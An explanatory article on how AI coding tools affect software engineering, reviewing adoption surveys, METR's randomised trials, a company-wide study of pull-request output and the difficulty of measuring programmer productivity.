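# Will AI permanently change software engineering? The evidence on productivity, skills and jobs

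## What do software engineers do, and how do they use AI?

Software engineers design, write, test and maintain computer programs. They are also called developers or programmers, although official job statistics separate these titles. Since 2022, most have started using tools built on large language models, which are AI systems that can write code because they have learned from huge collections of text and code to predict what comes next. The early tools finished a line that a developer had begun, but by 2026, tools could complete an entire task on their own. Researchers disagree about how much more software these tools help produce, how they affect programmers' skills, and how far they explain the weak job market for beginners.

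### From a request to a working program

For example, patients who book appointments on a clinic's website might want a text message the day before a visit. Somebody at the clinic's software supplier records the request as an issue, which is an entry in a shared task list. The team then discusses questions such as what should happen if a patient has no mobile number and who pays for the messages. An engineer then designs the feature, deciding where the program will store phone numbers, which part of it will send the messages, and what it will do when one fails to arrive.

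The engineer now writes the code, running the program along the way to check that it works. Every so often the engineer records a commit, a small, reversible set of changes with a short description. The commits go on a branch, a separate line of work, so they don't affect the main program while colleagues work on their own tasks. When the feature is complete, the engineer opens a pull request, which proposes adding the changes to the main program. In code review, a colleague, often with help from an automated tool, reads the changes, asks for corrections and merges them. Days or weeks later, the team packages the program as a release, a numbered version for its users. The economists Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, describe much the same sequence as the typical workflow on GitHub, a website where programmers store code and work on it together.

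Maintenance can then go on for years. The phone company may change how its service accepts messages, or half the patients may get their reminders at three in the morning after the clocks go back, and somebody has to find out why.

Writing code is a smaller part of the job than outsiders tend to assume. Most estimates put it well below half of working time, and some as low as a sixth, depending on whether they count testing and debugging (finding and fixing errors). Meetings, design, review, repairs and reading other people's code take up the rest. This limits how much output can rise from faster coding alone. If writing code took a third of an engineer's week, a tool that made it instantaneous would free that third, and output could rise by half at most.

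### Three generations of tools

AI coding tools began with autocomplete. GitHub launched Copilot, the earliest widely used tool of this kind, in June 2022. It works inside the editor and uses the code around the cursor to suggest the next few words or lines, which the developer accepts with a keystroke or ignores. The developer still decides what to build and where the code goes, and does everything from the commit onwards. After ChatGPT appeared that November, many developers also began pasting error messages into a chatbot and copying the answers back.

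Interactive agents arrived in early 2025. These are language models that can act on a computer as well as produce text. Cursor and Anthropic's Claude Code are well-known examples. The engineer at the clinic's supplier might type a sentence asking for reminders the day before each appointment. The agent then searches the project for the booking code, edits several files, runs the tests, reads the errors and tries again. The engineer watches, approves or rejects the changes, and remains responsible for the code that goes into the program.

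With an autonomous agent, the developer no longer has to watch the AI work. GitHub introduced one in May 2025, and developers assign it issues as they would a colleague. The agent starts a machine in the cloud, finds the relevant code, makes and tests its changes, and opens a draft pull request. The developer still has to describe the task well, review the result, and either send it back or merge it. In Demirer, Musolff and Yang's scheme, none of the three generations of tools plays a part in the last two stages, where pull requests are combined into whole projects and projects into releases.

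The two kinds of agent overlap, since Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex can work in either way. A developer may guide an agent through a small repair and then leave it to work on a large one unsupervised. As the tasks that AI can finish have grown longer, unsupervised work has become practical for more of the job.

Research has lagged behind these tools. *Usage, Effects and Requirements for AI Coding Assistants in the Enterprise* (Vukovic, Krishna and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 35 surveys from 2023 to 2025 of people who code with AI. Most of the surveys dealt with ChatGPT and Copilot and with short-term productivity, and the review found a notable lack of work on agents. Findings from 2023 about "AI coding" are nearly always about autocomplete or chatbots.

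### How many developers use AI, and for how much of their code?

Nearly all software engineers use AI. *AI Coding Agents* (2026), a JetBrains survey of more than 15,000 professional developers worldwide, found that 90% used coding agents at work at least weekly between May and July 2026, and 68% used them daily. JetBrains sells programming tools, including AI ones, so it has a stake in the answer, but it set quotas by region and reweighted the responses to correct for, among other things, how familiar people were with its products. Developers' preferences also change quickly. The share using Claude Code at work rose from 18% in January to 39%, while Copilot's share fell from 29% to 21% in a year.

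Other surveys have found lower figures for seemingly the same measure. Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, found in April 2026 that 37% of its respondents used AI agents daily at work, up from 14% in 2025 (*Agents on a leash*, 2026). The gap between 37% and 68% is probably due partly to the few months between the surveys, but more to differences in who was asked and how the questions were worded. Stack Overflow asked about agents in any kind of work, and its respondents included students, academics and executives.

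Developers use AI heavily, but few trust it with important decisions. In Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2026* (2026), which drew 30,903 responses, the most common answer about trust, given by 48%, was that they trust AI output when they can easily verify it. Fewer than 7% trusted it for many tasks including important decisions. Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026) reports that 67% of developers use AI to write code in areas they already know and 61% use it for debugging, but only 20% use it to deploy, run or repair live systems.

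How much code AI writes is harder to establish, and AI laboratories should be considered separately because few other companies can build their own models and fit them to their own code. Google, which develops some of the leading models, reports one of the higher shares. Its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in April 2026 that AI generated 75% of the company's new code, subject to engineers' approval, up from 50% the previous fall, according to EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code*. Google also has a commercial interest in the figure because it sells AI coding tools.

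For ordinary firms, most figures for the share of code that AI writes are developers' own estimates. JetBrains asked its 15,000 survey respondents for theirs (*How Much Code Do Developers Really Let Agents Write?*, 2026), and *AI-Generated Code Hits 47% of All New Code* (Cross, 2026) gives the survey's figure as 47%. In another survey, of 7,258 web developers, the average estimate doubled from 28% in 2025 to 56% in 2026 (*The Hype Meets the Data*, 2026). That survey was about AI, and its organisers concede that it probably attracted developers who already use and care about AI (reproduced in beSpacific's *State of Web Dev AI survey*). The highest of these estimates, 65% of committed code, is in Sonar's *State of Code Developer Survey 2027*. Sonar sells software that checks code, so it benefits commercially when AI writes more code. Its earlier figure of 42%, for 2025, included code that AI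 had only "significantly assisted", so it is risky to read the two figures as a trend.

At the low end, LeadDev's *Why AI isn’t writing most of your code (yet)* (2026) found in April that most teams used AI for a quarter of their code or less, with startups well ahead of large companies. This is consistent with an average near one half. If AI wrote 20% of the code at 55 out of 100 teams and 80% at the other 45, the average would be 47%, even though most teams would be below a quarter.

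Few estimates of how much code AI writes are based on measurement. *93% of developers use AI coding tools. Productivity hasn’t moved* relies on a measurement by the firm DX, which covers 4.2 million developers and puts the AI-written share of production code at about 27%. The same article debunks the popular claim that AI writes 41% of all code. That figure originally described people who already used Copilot, and the entrepreneur Emad Mostaque applied it to everyone. At ordinary firms in 2026, AI plausibly writes between about a quarter and about two thirds of code, and the share probably varies more between firms than between surveys.

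### Why productivity is hard to measure

Productivity is output per hour of work. Hours are fairly easy to count, but software has no natural unit of output, and each of the usual substitutes is flawed in a different way. The last column below shows how much Demirer and colleagues estimate each substitute rose among GitHub developers who adopted interactive agents.

| Measure | What it counts | How it misleads | Rise with interactive agents |
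|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | The amount of code a developer writes | Rewards wordy code; gives no credit for deleting bad code | 741% |
| Pull requests | Sets of changes a developer submits for review | A corrected typo counts as much as a new feature | 65% |
| Releases | Finished versions for users | Infrequent, and dependent on many people's decisions | 20% |
| Time per task | Hours from start to finish on one piece of work | Leaves out the reviewer's time and later repairs | No estimate |

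So, depending on the measure, the same developers with the same tools became either eight times as productive or a fifth more productive. Studies inside companies often measure throughput, the number of pull requests a developer produces in a given period. This is a sensible compromise, because someone thought each pull request was worth proposing, but it is still a proxy, and developers who know their managers are counting can split one change into three pull requests. Time per task suits experiments, where researchers can choose the tasks in advance. None of the four measures shows whether the software is good or whether anyone uses it.

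Surveys cost even less to run. In a small survey that Vukovic and colleagues ran at one technology company, 44 of 57 respondents reported a productivity gain of at least 25%. But people often misjudge their own working habits. JetBrains (2026) compared two years of log data from 800 developers with what developers said in a survey and interviews, and concluded that AI had changed their workflows in ways they often didn't notice.

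### How researchers separate cause from coincidence

Suppose that developers who use AI produce twice as many pull requests as those who do not. The tool may be responsible, or the keenest developers may have been the first to try it. The second possibility is a selection effect, a distortion that arises because the people or tasks in a study differ systematically from those left out. Similarly, if developers give AI only the easy tasks, those tasks will get done quickly with or without it.

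Surveys also have selection effects. Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026) notes that Stack Overflow recruits respondents mainly through its own website, blog and email list, so frequent visitors are more likely to take part. How this biases the results is unclear. Many developers now visit the site less for simple questions, and those who have replaced it entirely with a chatbot may never see the survey.

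A randomised trial deals with selection by leaving the choice to use AI to chance. Researchers might take 200 repairs that a team needs to make and toss a coin for each one to decide whether the developer may use AI. Because the toss doesn't depend on how hard a repair is, the two groups should be about equally difficult on average, and a clear difference in how long they take is good evidence that the tool had an effect. But trials are expensive, so they are often small and short, and developers may be using a newer generation of tools by the time the results come out.

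When AI tools weren't assigned at random, researchers often use difference-in-differences, which compares the change among adopters with the change among non-adopters over the same period. For example, one team might adopt an agent in January and go from 10 pull requests a week to 16, while a similar team without it goes from 10 to 12. The second team's increase presumably comes from something that affected both teams, such as a busy season, so the agent's estimated effect is four extra pull requests a week rather than six. This estimate is valid only if both teams' output would have changed by the same amount without the agent.

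The comparison also needs non-adopters, who are now hard to find. Demirer and colleagues, with data on more than 100,000 developers, therefore matched each adopter with a similarly active developer in the same calendar week one year earlier. People also often adopt a new tool just as they begin a burst of work, which can make it look as if the tool caused the burst. To check for this, the researchers ran the same analysis on coding tools without AI. Such checks make the estimates more believable, though they cannot rule out every other difference between adopters and non-adopters.

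### What "permanent change" could mean

Whether AI will permanently change software engineering involves several questions, and evidence on one may be little help with another. One is whether engineers write code themselves or direct agents and check the results, which surveys of adoption and studies of speed help answer. Another is who gets hired, for which the relevant evidence is payroll records and job advertisements, especially those for beginners. A third is how many engineers the world needs. That depends on how much software people want once it becomes cheaper to make, so measuring programmers' speed can't settle it.

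AI could change how software engineers work without reducing the number a company employs. A company with 100 engineers might let agents write nearly all its code, keep all 100 and stop hiring graduates. Another might need 120 because cheaper software brings in more orders. Some changes may also last longer than others. A hiring freeze can end within a year, but developers who have grown used to agents are unlikely to go back to typing every line.

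## Do AI tools make individual programmers faster?

By late 2026, AI tools probably made most programmers faster at most coding tasks, but nobody had measured the gain well. Early trials of autocomplete showed clear gains. In a careful experiment with newer tools in early 2025, experienced developers took longer when they could use AI, although they believed it had made them faster. The same researchers tried again later that year, but by then many developers wouldn't work without AI, even for pay.

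Most of these experiments measured how long tasks took. A change of −50% means that tasks took half as long with AI, and +100% means that they took twice as long. Some trials counted finished tasks instead, which gives a different percentage for the same improvement. For example, a developer who finishes 25% more tasks in the same hours spends 20% less time on each.

### The autocomplete trials

In the best-known early trial, from 2023, Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues recruited developers through the freelancing website Upwork and asked them to write a basic web server, a program that answers a browser's requests for pages. They randomly chose which developers could use GitHub Copilot, and that group took 56% less time than the rest. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026) gives a wide 95% confidence interval for this result, from 21% to 89%. Intervals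 calculated this way contain the true effect in about 95 out of 100 experiments.

This result is a weak guide to ordinary jobs. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, pointed out that writing a basic web server is unlike most software work, and that the AI had probably learned from many similar programs. The programmers also didn't have to understand a large existing program first. In a later trial with 96 of its own engineers, Google tested three AI features, including code completion, on a harder task, which Vukovic and colleagues describe as complex and typical of a large company. Engineers with AI took about 21% less time.

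Microsoft, the consultancy Accenture and an unnamed large electronics manufacturer tested Copilot on their developers' everyday work. Microsoft offered it to a random half of 1,746 developers in September 2022, and Accenture to about 60% of 320 developers in Southeast Asia in July 2023. The manufacturer gave everyone access within weeks, but randomized which teams got it first. Cui, Demirer and colleagues (2025) pooled the results for 4,867 developers in *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work*.

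Developers who used Copilot completed 26% more pull requests a week. The standard error, which measures how far an estimate is likely to be off by chance, was 10 percentage points, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 6% to 46%. If working hours and the size of pull requests stayed the same, developers spent about 21% less time on each one, which happens to match Google's figure.

The 26% applies only to people who used the tool. In all three companies, around 30% to 40% of engineers never tried it. Comparing users with non-users would have brought back the selection effect that random assignment is meant to remove. The researchers instead compared everyone with access to everyone without it, then scaled up the difference to account for the non-users. For example, if half of a group uses a tool and the group's output rises by 13%, the users' output must have risen by 26%, assuming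 access did nothing for the other half.

Even with thousands of developers, the estimate is imprecise. Output varied enormously from person to person, and developers at Microsoft completed no pull requests in 63% of the weeks on record. Microsoft's trial also began before ChatGPT existed, when few people had heard of AI coding, and only 8.5% of the developers with access signed up in the first two weeks. Reminders in February 2023 raised the share to over 40%, but by then the control group had heard of these tools and wanted them, and Microsoft ended the trial in early May. The two groups' use of the tool differed substantially for only about two months.

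The less experienced programmers in these studies gained more from AI. Microsoft was the only company to supply data on rank and hiring date, and Copilot clearly raised the output of its recent hires and junior developers. Cui and colleagues found no significant gain among its senior developers or those who had been there longer. In the web server trial, too, the less experienced freelancers gained more. An expert working on familiar code might therefore gain little from AI, and a 2025 experiment tested that case.

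### METR's trial with experienced developers

METR is a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do and what risks they pose. Between February and June 2025, its researchers had 16 developers work on open-source projects, whose code anyone may read and propose changes to. The projects were mature and averaged 1.1 million lines of code. The developers were experts on them, and had on average contributed to their project for five years and made 1,500 commits.

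Each developer listed fixes and new features that the project needed, broke up any that would take more than two hours, and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin toss then determined whether the developer could use AI on that task. METR fixed the list before the toss, so developers couldn't appear more productive by splitting one change into several. When AI was allowed, developers could use any AI tool or none. Most used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which were among the best models at the time. The developers earned $150 an hour, recorded their screens, and reported their own hours, including time spent on corrections after code review.

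The developers finished 246 tasks, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, with a confidence interval from +2% to +39%. The raw averages differed by 34%, but the tasks with AI allowed were slightly harder, judging by the developers' forecasts, and Becker and colleagues corrected for this.

Before the experiment, the developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20%. For a task that takes two hours without AI, they expected to need about 1 hour 31 minutes with it, later believed they had needed 1 hour 36 minutes, and in fact needed 2 hours 23 minutes. Outside experts made even less accurate predictions, although they knew the design of the experiment and the projects involved. Economists predicted a 39% reduction and machine learning specialists 38%.

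The developers could tell long tasks from short ones, but they misjudged how AI would affect the time a task took. Their forecasts for each task correlated fairly well with the hours they later reported (about 0.6, where 1 is a perfect match), both with and without AI.

Counting lines of code would also have given the wrong answer. METR researcher Kwa (2026) looked at the ten developers who had completed tasks both with and without AI allowed, and found that their pull requests contained between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines when AI was allowed. A company that tracked lines of code might have reported a large gain even though the work took these developers longer.

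### Why did AI slow them down?

Developers could choose when to use AI, so if they had always known when it would save time, they could have avoided the slowdown by using it only then. The slowdown therefore means that they misjudged the tool or wanted something from it besides speed. Becker and colleagues found good evidence that developers misjudged it. The evidence for the second explanation was mixed, but some developers said that working with AI took less effort, and people may accept a slower method if it's less tiring.

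To see where the time went, METR's researchers labelled developers' activities in screen recordings at intervals of about ten seconds, and analysed 74 recordings that passed their checks. With AI, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up. But they also had to write instructions for the AI, wait for it (4% of their time) and check or clean up its output (9%). They accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions, and most said they had to make major changes to the code it produced.

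The setting was difficult for AI tools. Developers reported that the tools did worse in large, complicated projects and did not take into account unwritten knowledge, such as why a piece of code was written in an unusual way. Becker and colleagues also found that developers were slowed down more on the tasks they knew best, probably because someone who already knows which lines to change gains little from explaining the problem to an AI tool.

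One participant maintains jsdom, a program of about a million lines that imitates most of a web browser. The developer did 19 tasks on weekends and could use AI on nine of them. Some involved writing many similar tests, but the agent didn't follow the conventions in neighbouring files. After several rounds of better instructions, it produced three or four good tests in a row and then went wrong again. One batch took 4 hours 20 minutes instead of the predicted hour. In another task, a model kept adding a constant that isn't in the official web standards, even after the developer objected. The developer said that getting the agent to do everything felt like a game and was more fun than repeatedly typing similar code, but didn't think it was faster.

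Critics of the trial have suggested that participants slowed down because they didn't know how to use the tools. Only 44% had used Cursor before, and Kwa also thinks inexperience was part of the cause. The evidence for this is unclear. Developers who already knew Cursor slowed down about as much as the others, and Becker and colleagues saw no clear improvement over the first 30 to 50 hours of use. The jsdom maintainer had barely used agents but still doubted that practice would have helped much. The maintainer suspected that running several agents at once would have helped, but METR's trial wasn't designed to measure that.

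The researchers examined 21 possible explanations, found evidence for five and evidence against six, and couldn't settle the other ten. They also warned against applying the result to all programming, since AI could still bring large gains on small new projects or unfamiliar code. The confidence interval comes close to zero and covers only chance variation within this experiment, so other developers or projects might have produced a different average.

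The evidence that the developers overestimated AI's benefit is stronger. Even if AI slowed them down by only 2%, their estimate of its effect on their time was too optimistic by more than 20 percentage points.

The autocomplete trials and METR's can all be right, because they covered different people doing different work. They also measured different things, which is common in this field. In *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results*, Wittig and Mailach (2026) reviewed research on AI coding assistants and counted 187 indicators of productivity or something related to it. A typical study used five. They concluded that the tools can help, but the evidence doesn't support a single answer for every setting.

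### METR tries again

METR began a second experiment in August 2025, as agents such as Claude Code and Codex were spreading. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reported the results in February 2026 and warned that they were unreliable. The data came from 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, and covered more than 800 tasks in 143 projects (METR, 2026). The new recruits came from a wider range of projects, some of them smaller and younger. The last column of the table applies each result to work that would take ten hours without AI.

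| METR's experiments | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval | Ten hours of work becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025, 16 developers | +19% | +2% to +39% | 11.9 hours |
| Late 2025, 10 returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% | 8.2 hours |
| Late 2025, 47 new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% | 9.6 hours |

Both intervals from late 2025 include zero, so on these numbers alone either group might have gained nothing. The new recruits, who worked on smaller and younger projects, seem to have gained less than the returning experts. They should have gained more if size and familiarity caused the first slowdown, but the intervals overlap so much that the difference may be chance.

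The bigger problem was who took part and what they worked on. More developers than before said they wouldn't want to do half of their work without AI, and some turned METR down for that reason. One participant compared working without AI to walking across a city after getting used to taking an Uber. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which may have put some developers off, but the researchers think enthusiasm for AI was the main cause. Either way, the experiment was missing many of the people who expected the most from AI.

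Between 30% and 50% of the developers who took part also told METR that they had kept some tasks out of the experiment because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One said they avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI but twenty without it. Other developers submitted tasks but left some unfinished when the coin toss ruled out AI, and one finished none of these. If people gave up on the slowest tasks, work without AI would look faster than it really was, which would again hide some of AI's benefit.

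Agents made it hard to measure how long developers spent on a task. If a developer gives an agent a task, works on something else for 40 minutes and then checks the result, the task might have taken 45 minutes or five, depending on whether the wait counts. Developers who worked this way told METR that they had difficulty reporting their time.

METR concluded that its figures were probably a lower bound on how much AI was helping these developers, and that AI likely sped them up more in early 2026 than it had a year before. But it called the data very weak evidence for the size of that change. It also noted that the error was limited because only a minority of developers and tasks seemed to be missing.

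### How missing tasks hide a gain

An invented example shows how much a minority of tasks can matter. A developer has ten tasks that each take two hours by hand, or 20 hours in all. AI saves only 5% on six of them, so 12 hours become 11.4. It cuts each of the other four to half an hour, so eight hours become two. The whole list now takes 13.4 hours, a true saving of 33%.

Now suppose a researcher offers to pay the developer to take part in a trial in which a coin toss decides whether AI is allowed on each task. The developer doesn't want to risk spending two hours on a task that should take 30 minutes with AI, and so submits only the other six. The trial will show a saving of 5%, even if the researcher assigns the tasks fairly and records the time accurately. Recruiting a thousand more developers who choose tasks in the same way would make the estimate more precise but wouldn't correct the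 error.

METR's data show some sign of this pattern. The blog post *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) estimated that AI saved 6% across the whole sample, 12% on tasks that developers had expected it to speed up greatly, and 25% for the developer who benefited most. So leaving out the promising tasks probably did lower the average. But 12% is far below the saving on the four easy tasks in the example, and the true average could be several times higher only if the tasks developers withheld were quite different from the ones they submitted. They may well have been, if the developer who spoke of two hours instead of twenty was typical.

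Selection can also exaggerate AI's benefit. If the developer in the example described only the four quick tasks, the reported saving would be 75%. Developers also do some tasks only because AI makes them quick. Kwa mentions colleagues who used AI to diagram how all the tasks in a project depended on one another, which they wouldn't have done by hand. Doing such a task 20 times as fast saves little if it was hardly worth doing.

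### Trials in which everyone uses AI

Researchers can recruit people who refuse to give up AI by letting everyone use it and varying the model. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (30 November 2026) reports a pilot that randomly assigned participants to Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Everyone had eight hours of active working time to speed up the same script for fine-tuning (training an existing AI model further). Because the task was fixed, nobody could withhold a favourite task. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, making them about 1.8 times as fast.

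This large difference between two models that were both available in 2026 suggests that results from early 2025 went out of date quickly. But the pilot had no group working without AI, so it can't show how much either model helps. Making one script run faster is also an unusually clear goal, because the running time shows whether each attempt worked, and much of a programmer's work has no such measure.

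A better model seems to have mattered much less in everyday work. In June 2026, a US export-control order cut off access to Fable 5 for about two and a half weeks, and developers who had used it in Claude Code mostly went back to Opus 4.8. Yining Hua of Harvard used the interruption as a natural experiment. The rate at which developers got their work merged barely changed, according to Pipeline Mag's *A Better Coding Model Didn't Get Developers More Work Merged* (2026), an AI-generated summary of Hua's paper.

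The two results are compatible. Opus 4.8 is a later model than the one in METR's pilot, so the drop in quality was probably smaller. Developers can also put off their hardest tasks for two weeks. Merging also depends on reviewers, who don't have more time when the author gets a better model. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) likewise found, using data from 718 firms, that gains in coding don't fully carry through to software output.

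### What programmers say about their own speed

Surveys can include people who would never join a trial, and respondents report far larger gains than METR measured in its two 2025 experiments. In May 2026, METR published a survey of 349 technical workers, including 87 software engineers and 129 academics and doctoral students. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. That would mean tasks took 67% less time, compared with 18% less for the returning developers a few months earlier.

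METR also asked about the value of people's work, which it considers more important than speed. Someone who uses AI to build a dashboard in an hour instead of a week has worked very fast, but the dashboard may add little to the project. In one question, METR asked respondents how many copies of themselves, without access to AI, their team would need to hire to replace them. Across three versions of the value question, the median answers ranged from 1.4 to 2 times as much value. So by their own account, much of the respondents' extra speed went into less valuable work.

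Even the lower figures may be too high. METR's first trial showed that developers could finish weeks of work with AI and still be wrong about whether it saved them time. METR's own employees, who knew that result well, reported smaller gains in value than any other group. The researchers also examined seven people who claimed at least a tenfold increase on two or more questions. They were able to inspect public work by two of the seven and were confident that both had overstated the gain.

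The sample was also far from random. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, and other respondents came through its staff's professional networks. Half of the respondents regularly used Claude Code, and people who used AI more reported larger gains. Surveys inside AI companies have similar problems. Kwa advises discounting a March 2026 survey at Anthropic in which the median employee reported four times as much output. In a review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) gave little weight to the company's staff survey, partly because of its small sample and the framing of its questions.

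METR considers a typical gain in value of around two times, as reported in its survey, plausible, but the respondents' answers about the past are a reason for caution. The median respondent thought that AI had already made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, when the developers in METR's first trial were taking longer with AI but believed that it saved them time. The comparison is loose because the respondents were different people doing different work. They also thought that the gain had grown to two times by March 2026, and METR's two trials moved in the same direction. The change in task time with AI went from +19% for all 16 developers in the first trial to −18% for the ten who returned for the second. Surveys and experiments therefore both indicate that the tools became more useful over that year, though their estimates of the time saved differ widely.

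## What happens when a whole company adopts AI coding?

A company may not get more done when its programmers work faster, because their changes can pile up waiting for review. The best-documented case is a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer told engineers in June 2025 to use AI to double the number of pull requests they merged. They reached the target in April 2026. By then people were checking a much smaller share of the code, and it is unclear how much of the doubling AI caused.

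*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tracked the company's developers before and after the order. Its main estimate, in the version revised on 2 December 2026, is that AI raised a typical AI user's output by 46%, well short of doubling it.

### How the researchers compared developers with themselves

The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026, excluding automated accounts. The company also logged use of Cursor and Claude Code, so the researchers knew the month each developer first used either tool. The main analysis includes the 564 developers who were active in at least three months. The logs show AI use by 451 of them and none by the other 113.

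Comparing the output of these two groups directly would have introduced a selection effect, so He and colleagues compared each developer's output with their own output before adoption. Suppose a developer opened 20 pull requests a month until September, then started using Claude Code and opened 30. If this developer has always been more skilled than others or works on a busier team, that doesn't explain the increase, because it was equally true in August.

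Colleagues' output may also have risen over the same months, so the researchers accounted for this using difference-in-differences, with a separate adoption date for each developer.

As far as the researchers could tell, adopters' output had followed the same trend as their colleagues' before adoption, which supports the comparison. The target applied to everyone, including people who didn't use AI, so any pressure they all felt equally cancels out. The method can't rule out that some developers decided to work harder in the month they started using AI.

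### Why a doubling became 1.46

The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, 2.09 times as many. New hires don't explain the increase, since the 246 developers active in both periods also more than doubled their output. Merged pull requests per engineer, the measure used in the order, increased by a factor of 2.31 when idle months are counted.

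Much of the increase came in early 2026 and occurred among all developers at once, even those with no recorded AI use. The main estimate excludes this shared increase because it compares each AI user with colleagues in the same month. The excluded increase is roughly a factor of 1.43 (2.09 divided by 1.46).

AI may also have caused some of the shared increase. For example, automated reviewers served everyone, and some developers used AI tools that the logs didn't cover. The rest could have come from the target or from changes in the company's work. He and colleagues therefore estimate that AI multiplied the company's throughput by between about 1.5, if AI caused none of the shared increase, and 2.09, if it caused all of it.

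Even 1.5 may be too high. The main estimate partly compares new AI users with colleagues who adopted earlier, which can distort the result if AI is still changing those colleagues' output. Two stricter methods compare AI users only with developers who haven't adopted AI yet. They average the gain over all the months since adoption, and this average is lower than the gain by April 2026 because most developers used AI less at the start. In the table, 1.22 means 22% more pull requests.

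| How the researchers estimated AI's effect | Average since adoption | At April 2026 levels of use |
|---|---|---|
| Before and after adoption, with one adjustment for the period after the order | 1.42 | 1.81 |
| Same, but compared with colleagues in the same month (main method) | 1.22 | 1.46 |
| First stricter method | 1.18 | No estimate |
| Second stricter method | 1.14 | No estimate |

Neither of the stricter results is statistically significant at the usual 5% level. By early 2026 nearly everyone had adopted AI, so both methods relied on the few developers who hadn't, and their output was rising too. The stricter methods understate AI's effect if that rise came from AI that reached everyone, but they may be more accurate if it came from something else.

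The comparison group also seems to have included some AI users. Of the 113 developers who had supposedly never used AI, 36 had opened at least one pull request that the company labelled as written with it. When He and colleagues counted these 36 as adopters, the 1.42 in the first row rose to about 1.51. All the estimates show a gain, but its size depends heavily on the choice of comparison group.

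### Who gained the most?

Little happened when the order was issued, so the researchers looked at what happened after each developer began using AI. In the main estimate, output jumped by about 12% at adoption. A further gain of roughly 31% was associated with accumulated use, measured by the number of lines AI had written for that developer. Together, the two gains compound to about 46%.

The average gain was 1.32-fold three months after adoption, fell to 1.27-fold after six and rose to 1.41-fold after nine, so developers did not improve steadily with practice. How much they used AI predicted their output better than how long they had been using it.

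The quarter of adopters who used AI the most roughly tripled their output. Average users gained between 5% and 26%, and light users gained nothing. But He and colleagues grouped people by how much they used AI after adopting it, and a large, straightforward project might lead someone both to use AI heavily and to open many pull requests, so getting light users to use AI more wouldn't necessarily triple their output.

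The gains also differed by the age of the code. Adoption raised output by 44% in repositories (stores of a project's code) that the company had created since 2022, but by only 12% in older ones, and the 12% gain may be due to chance. This fits METR's early-2025 trial, in which AI slowed experts down on large, mature projects. The newer repositories also used more modern technology, so age may not explain the difference.

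Seniority made less difference than it did in the autocomplete trials, where junior developers gained most. Here, ordinary engineers gained 27% and the senior grades around 40%, a difference that could be due to chance. Managers gained 86%, probably because many had written little code before and AI let them start again.

Developers who used AI also didn't pull further ahead of non-users after new Claude models came out in September and November 2025 and February 2026. That is weak evidence about the models, because only 36 developers had a month without recorded AI use after the last release.

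All this use became expensive. AI companies charge by the token, a short piece of text that a model reads or writes. Between July 2025 and April 2026, spending on Claude Code rose from $42 to $856 a month per developer, while pull requests per developer rose about 1.7-fold. Token spending per pull request therefore rose from about $1.60 to $19. Each additional pull request cost about $45 if AI caused the whole increase, and more if it caused only part of it.

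$856 would pay for less than six hours of work at the $150 an hour that METR paid its first participants. The company could easily gain more than it spends if the extra pull requests are useful. But the figure excludes spending on Cursor and the time people spent reviewing.

### Did developers game the target?

Developers who are told to double their pull requests could split each one in two without doing more work. He and colleagues ran four checks for this kind of gaming, and all four suggest that the developers were doing more work.

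One check was when output rose. If developers had used a trick that requires no AI, output should have risen for everyone soon after the order. It changed little then, and rose most clearly when each developer started using AI.

The researchers then looked at the size of pull requests, since splitting work makes them smaller. The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, and the share with ten lines or fewer fell from 31% to 22%. But the number of files per pull request didn't change, so part of the growth may be AI writing wordier code. When the researchers compared adopters with colleagues in the same month, the immediate increase in total lines changed was small enough that it could have been due to chance.

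Developers don't seem to have padded their numbers mainly with routine chores, such as updating the outside software that a program relies on. He and colleagues sorted pull requests by their titles and labels and found that new features grew 2.1-fold and bug fixes 2.6-fold, compared with 1.8-fold for all pull requests. Maintenance grew at about the average rate. However, a third of the pull requests didn't fit any category, and AI tends to write tidier titles, which makes its work easier to classify. The researchers also couldn't tell whether the extra fixes repaired old mistakes or new ones that AI had made.

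The last check was whether developers were working more. They were active on 15.2 days a month in April 2026, up from 14.1, and the share of their activity outside normal hours rose from 7% to 11%. Pull requests per active day rose much more, from 1.4 to 2.5. The extra active days explain at most a fifth of the total gain, though they may explain about half of the initial jump under the stricter monthly comparison.

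These checks make simple cheating unlikely, but they can't show whether the extra code was worth writing. A developer who builds a feature no customer wants will pass all four.

### When companies reward AI use

Some companies set targets for how much their staff use AI. These targets are easier to game than targets for output. A medical-device company required about 5,000 employees to send at least 200 queries a month to its internal AI assistant. Gong, Hou and colleagues (2026) found in *When Less Is More* that many employees stopped at almost exactly 200, and that 31% of queries were repeated or had nothing to do with work.

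The company then changed its incentives and halved the target. Queries fell by 30%, and repeated or off-task ones made up about 90% of the drop. Useful queries barely changed, and sales staff sold 7% more a month. Most of these employees probably weren't programmers, but programmers have also inflated their AI use. Amazon employees reportedly ran AI agents on pointless tasks to climb an unofficial leaderboard of token use, which Amazon shut down in May 2026 (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Amazon warns against tokenmaxxing*).

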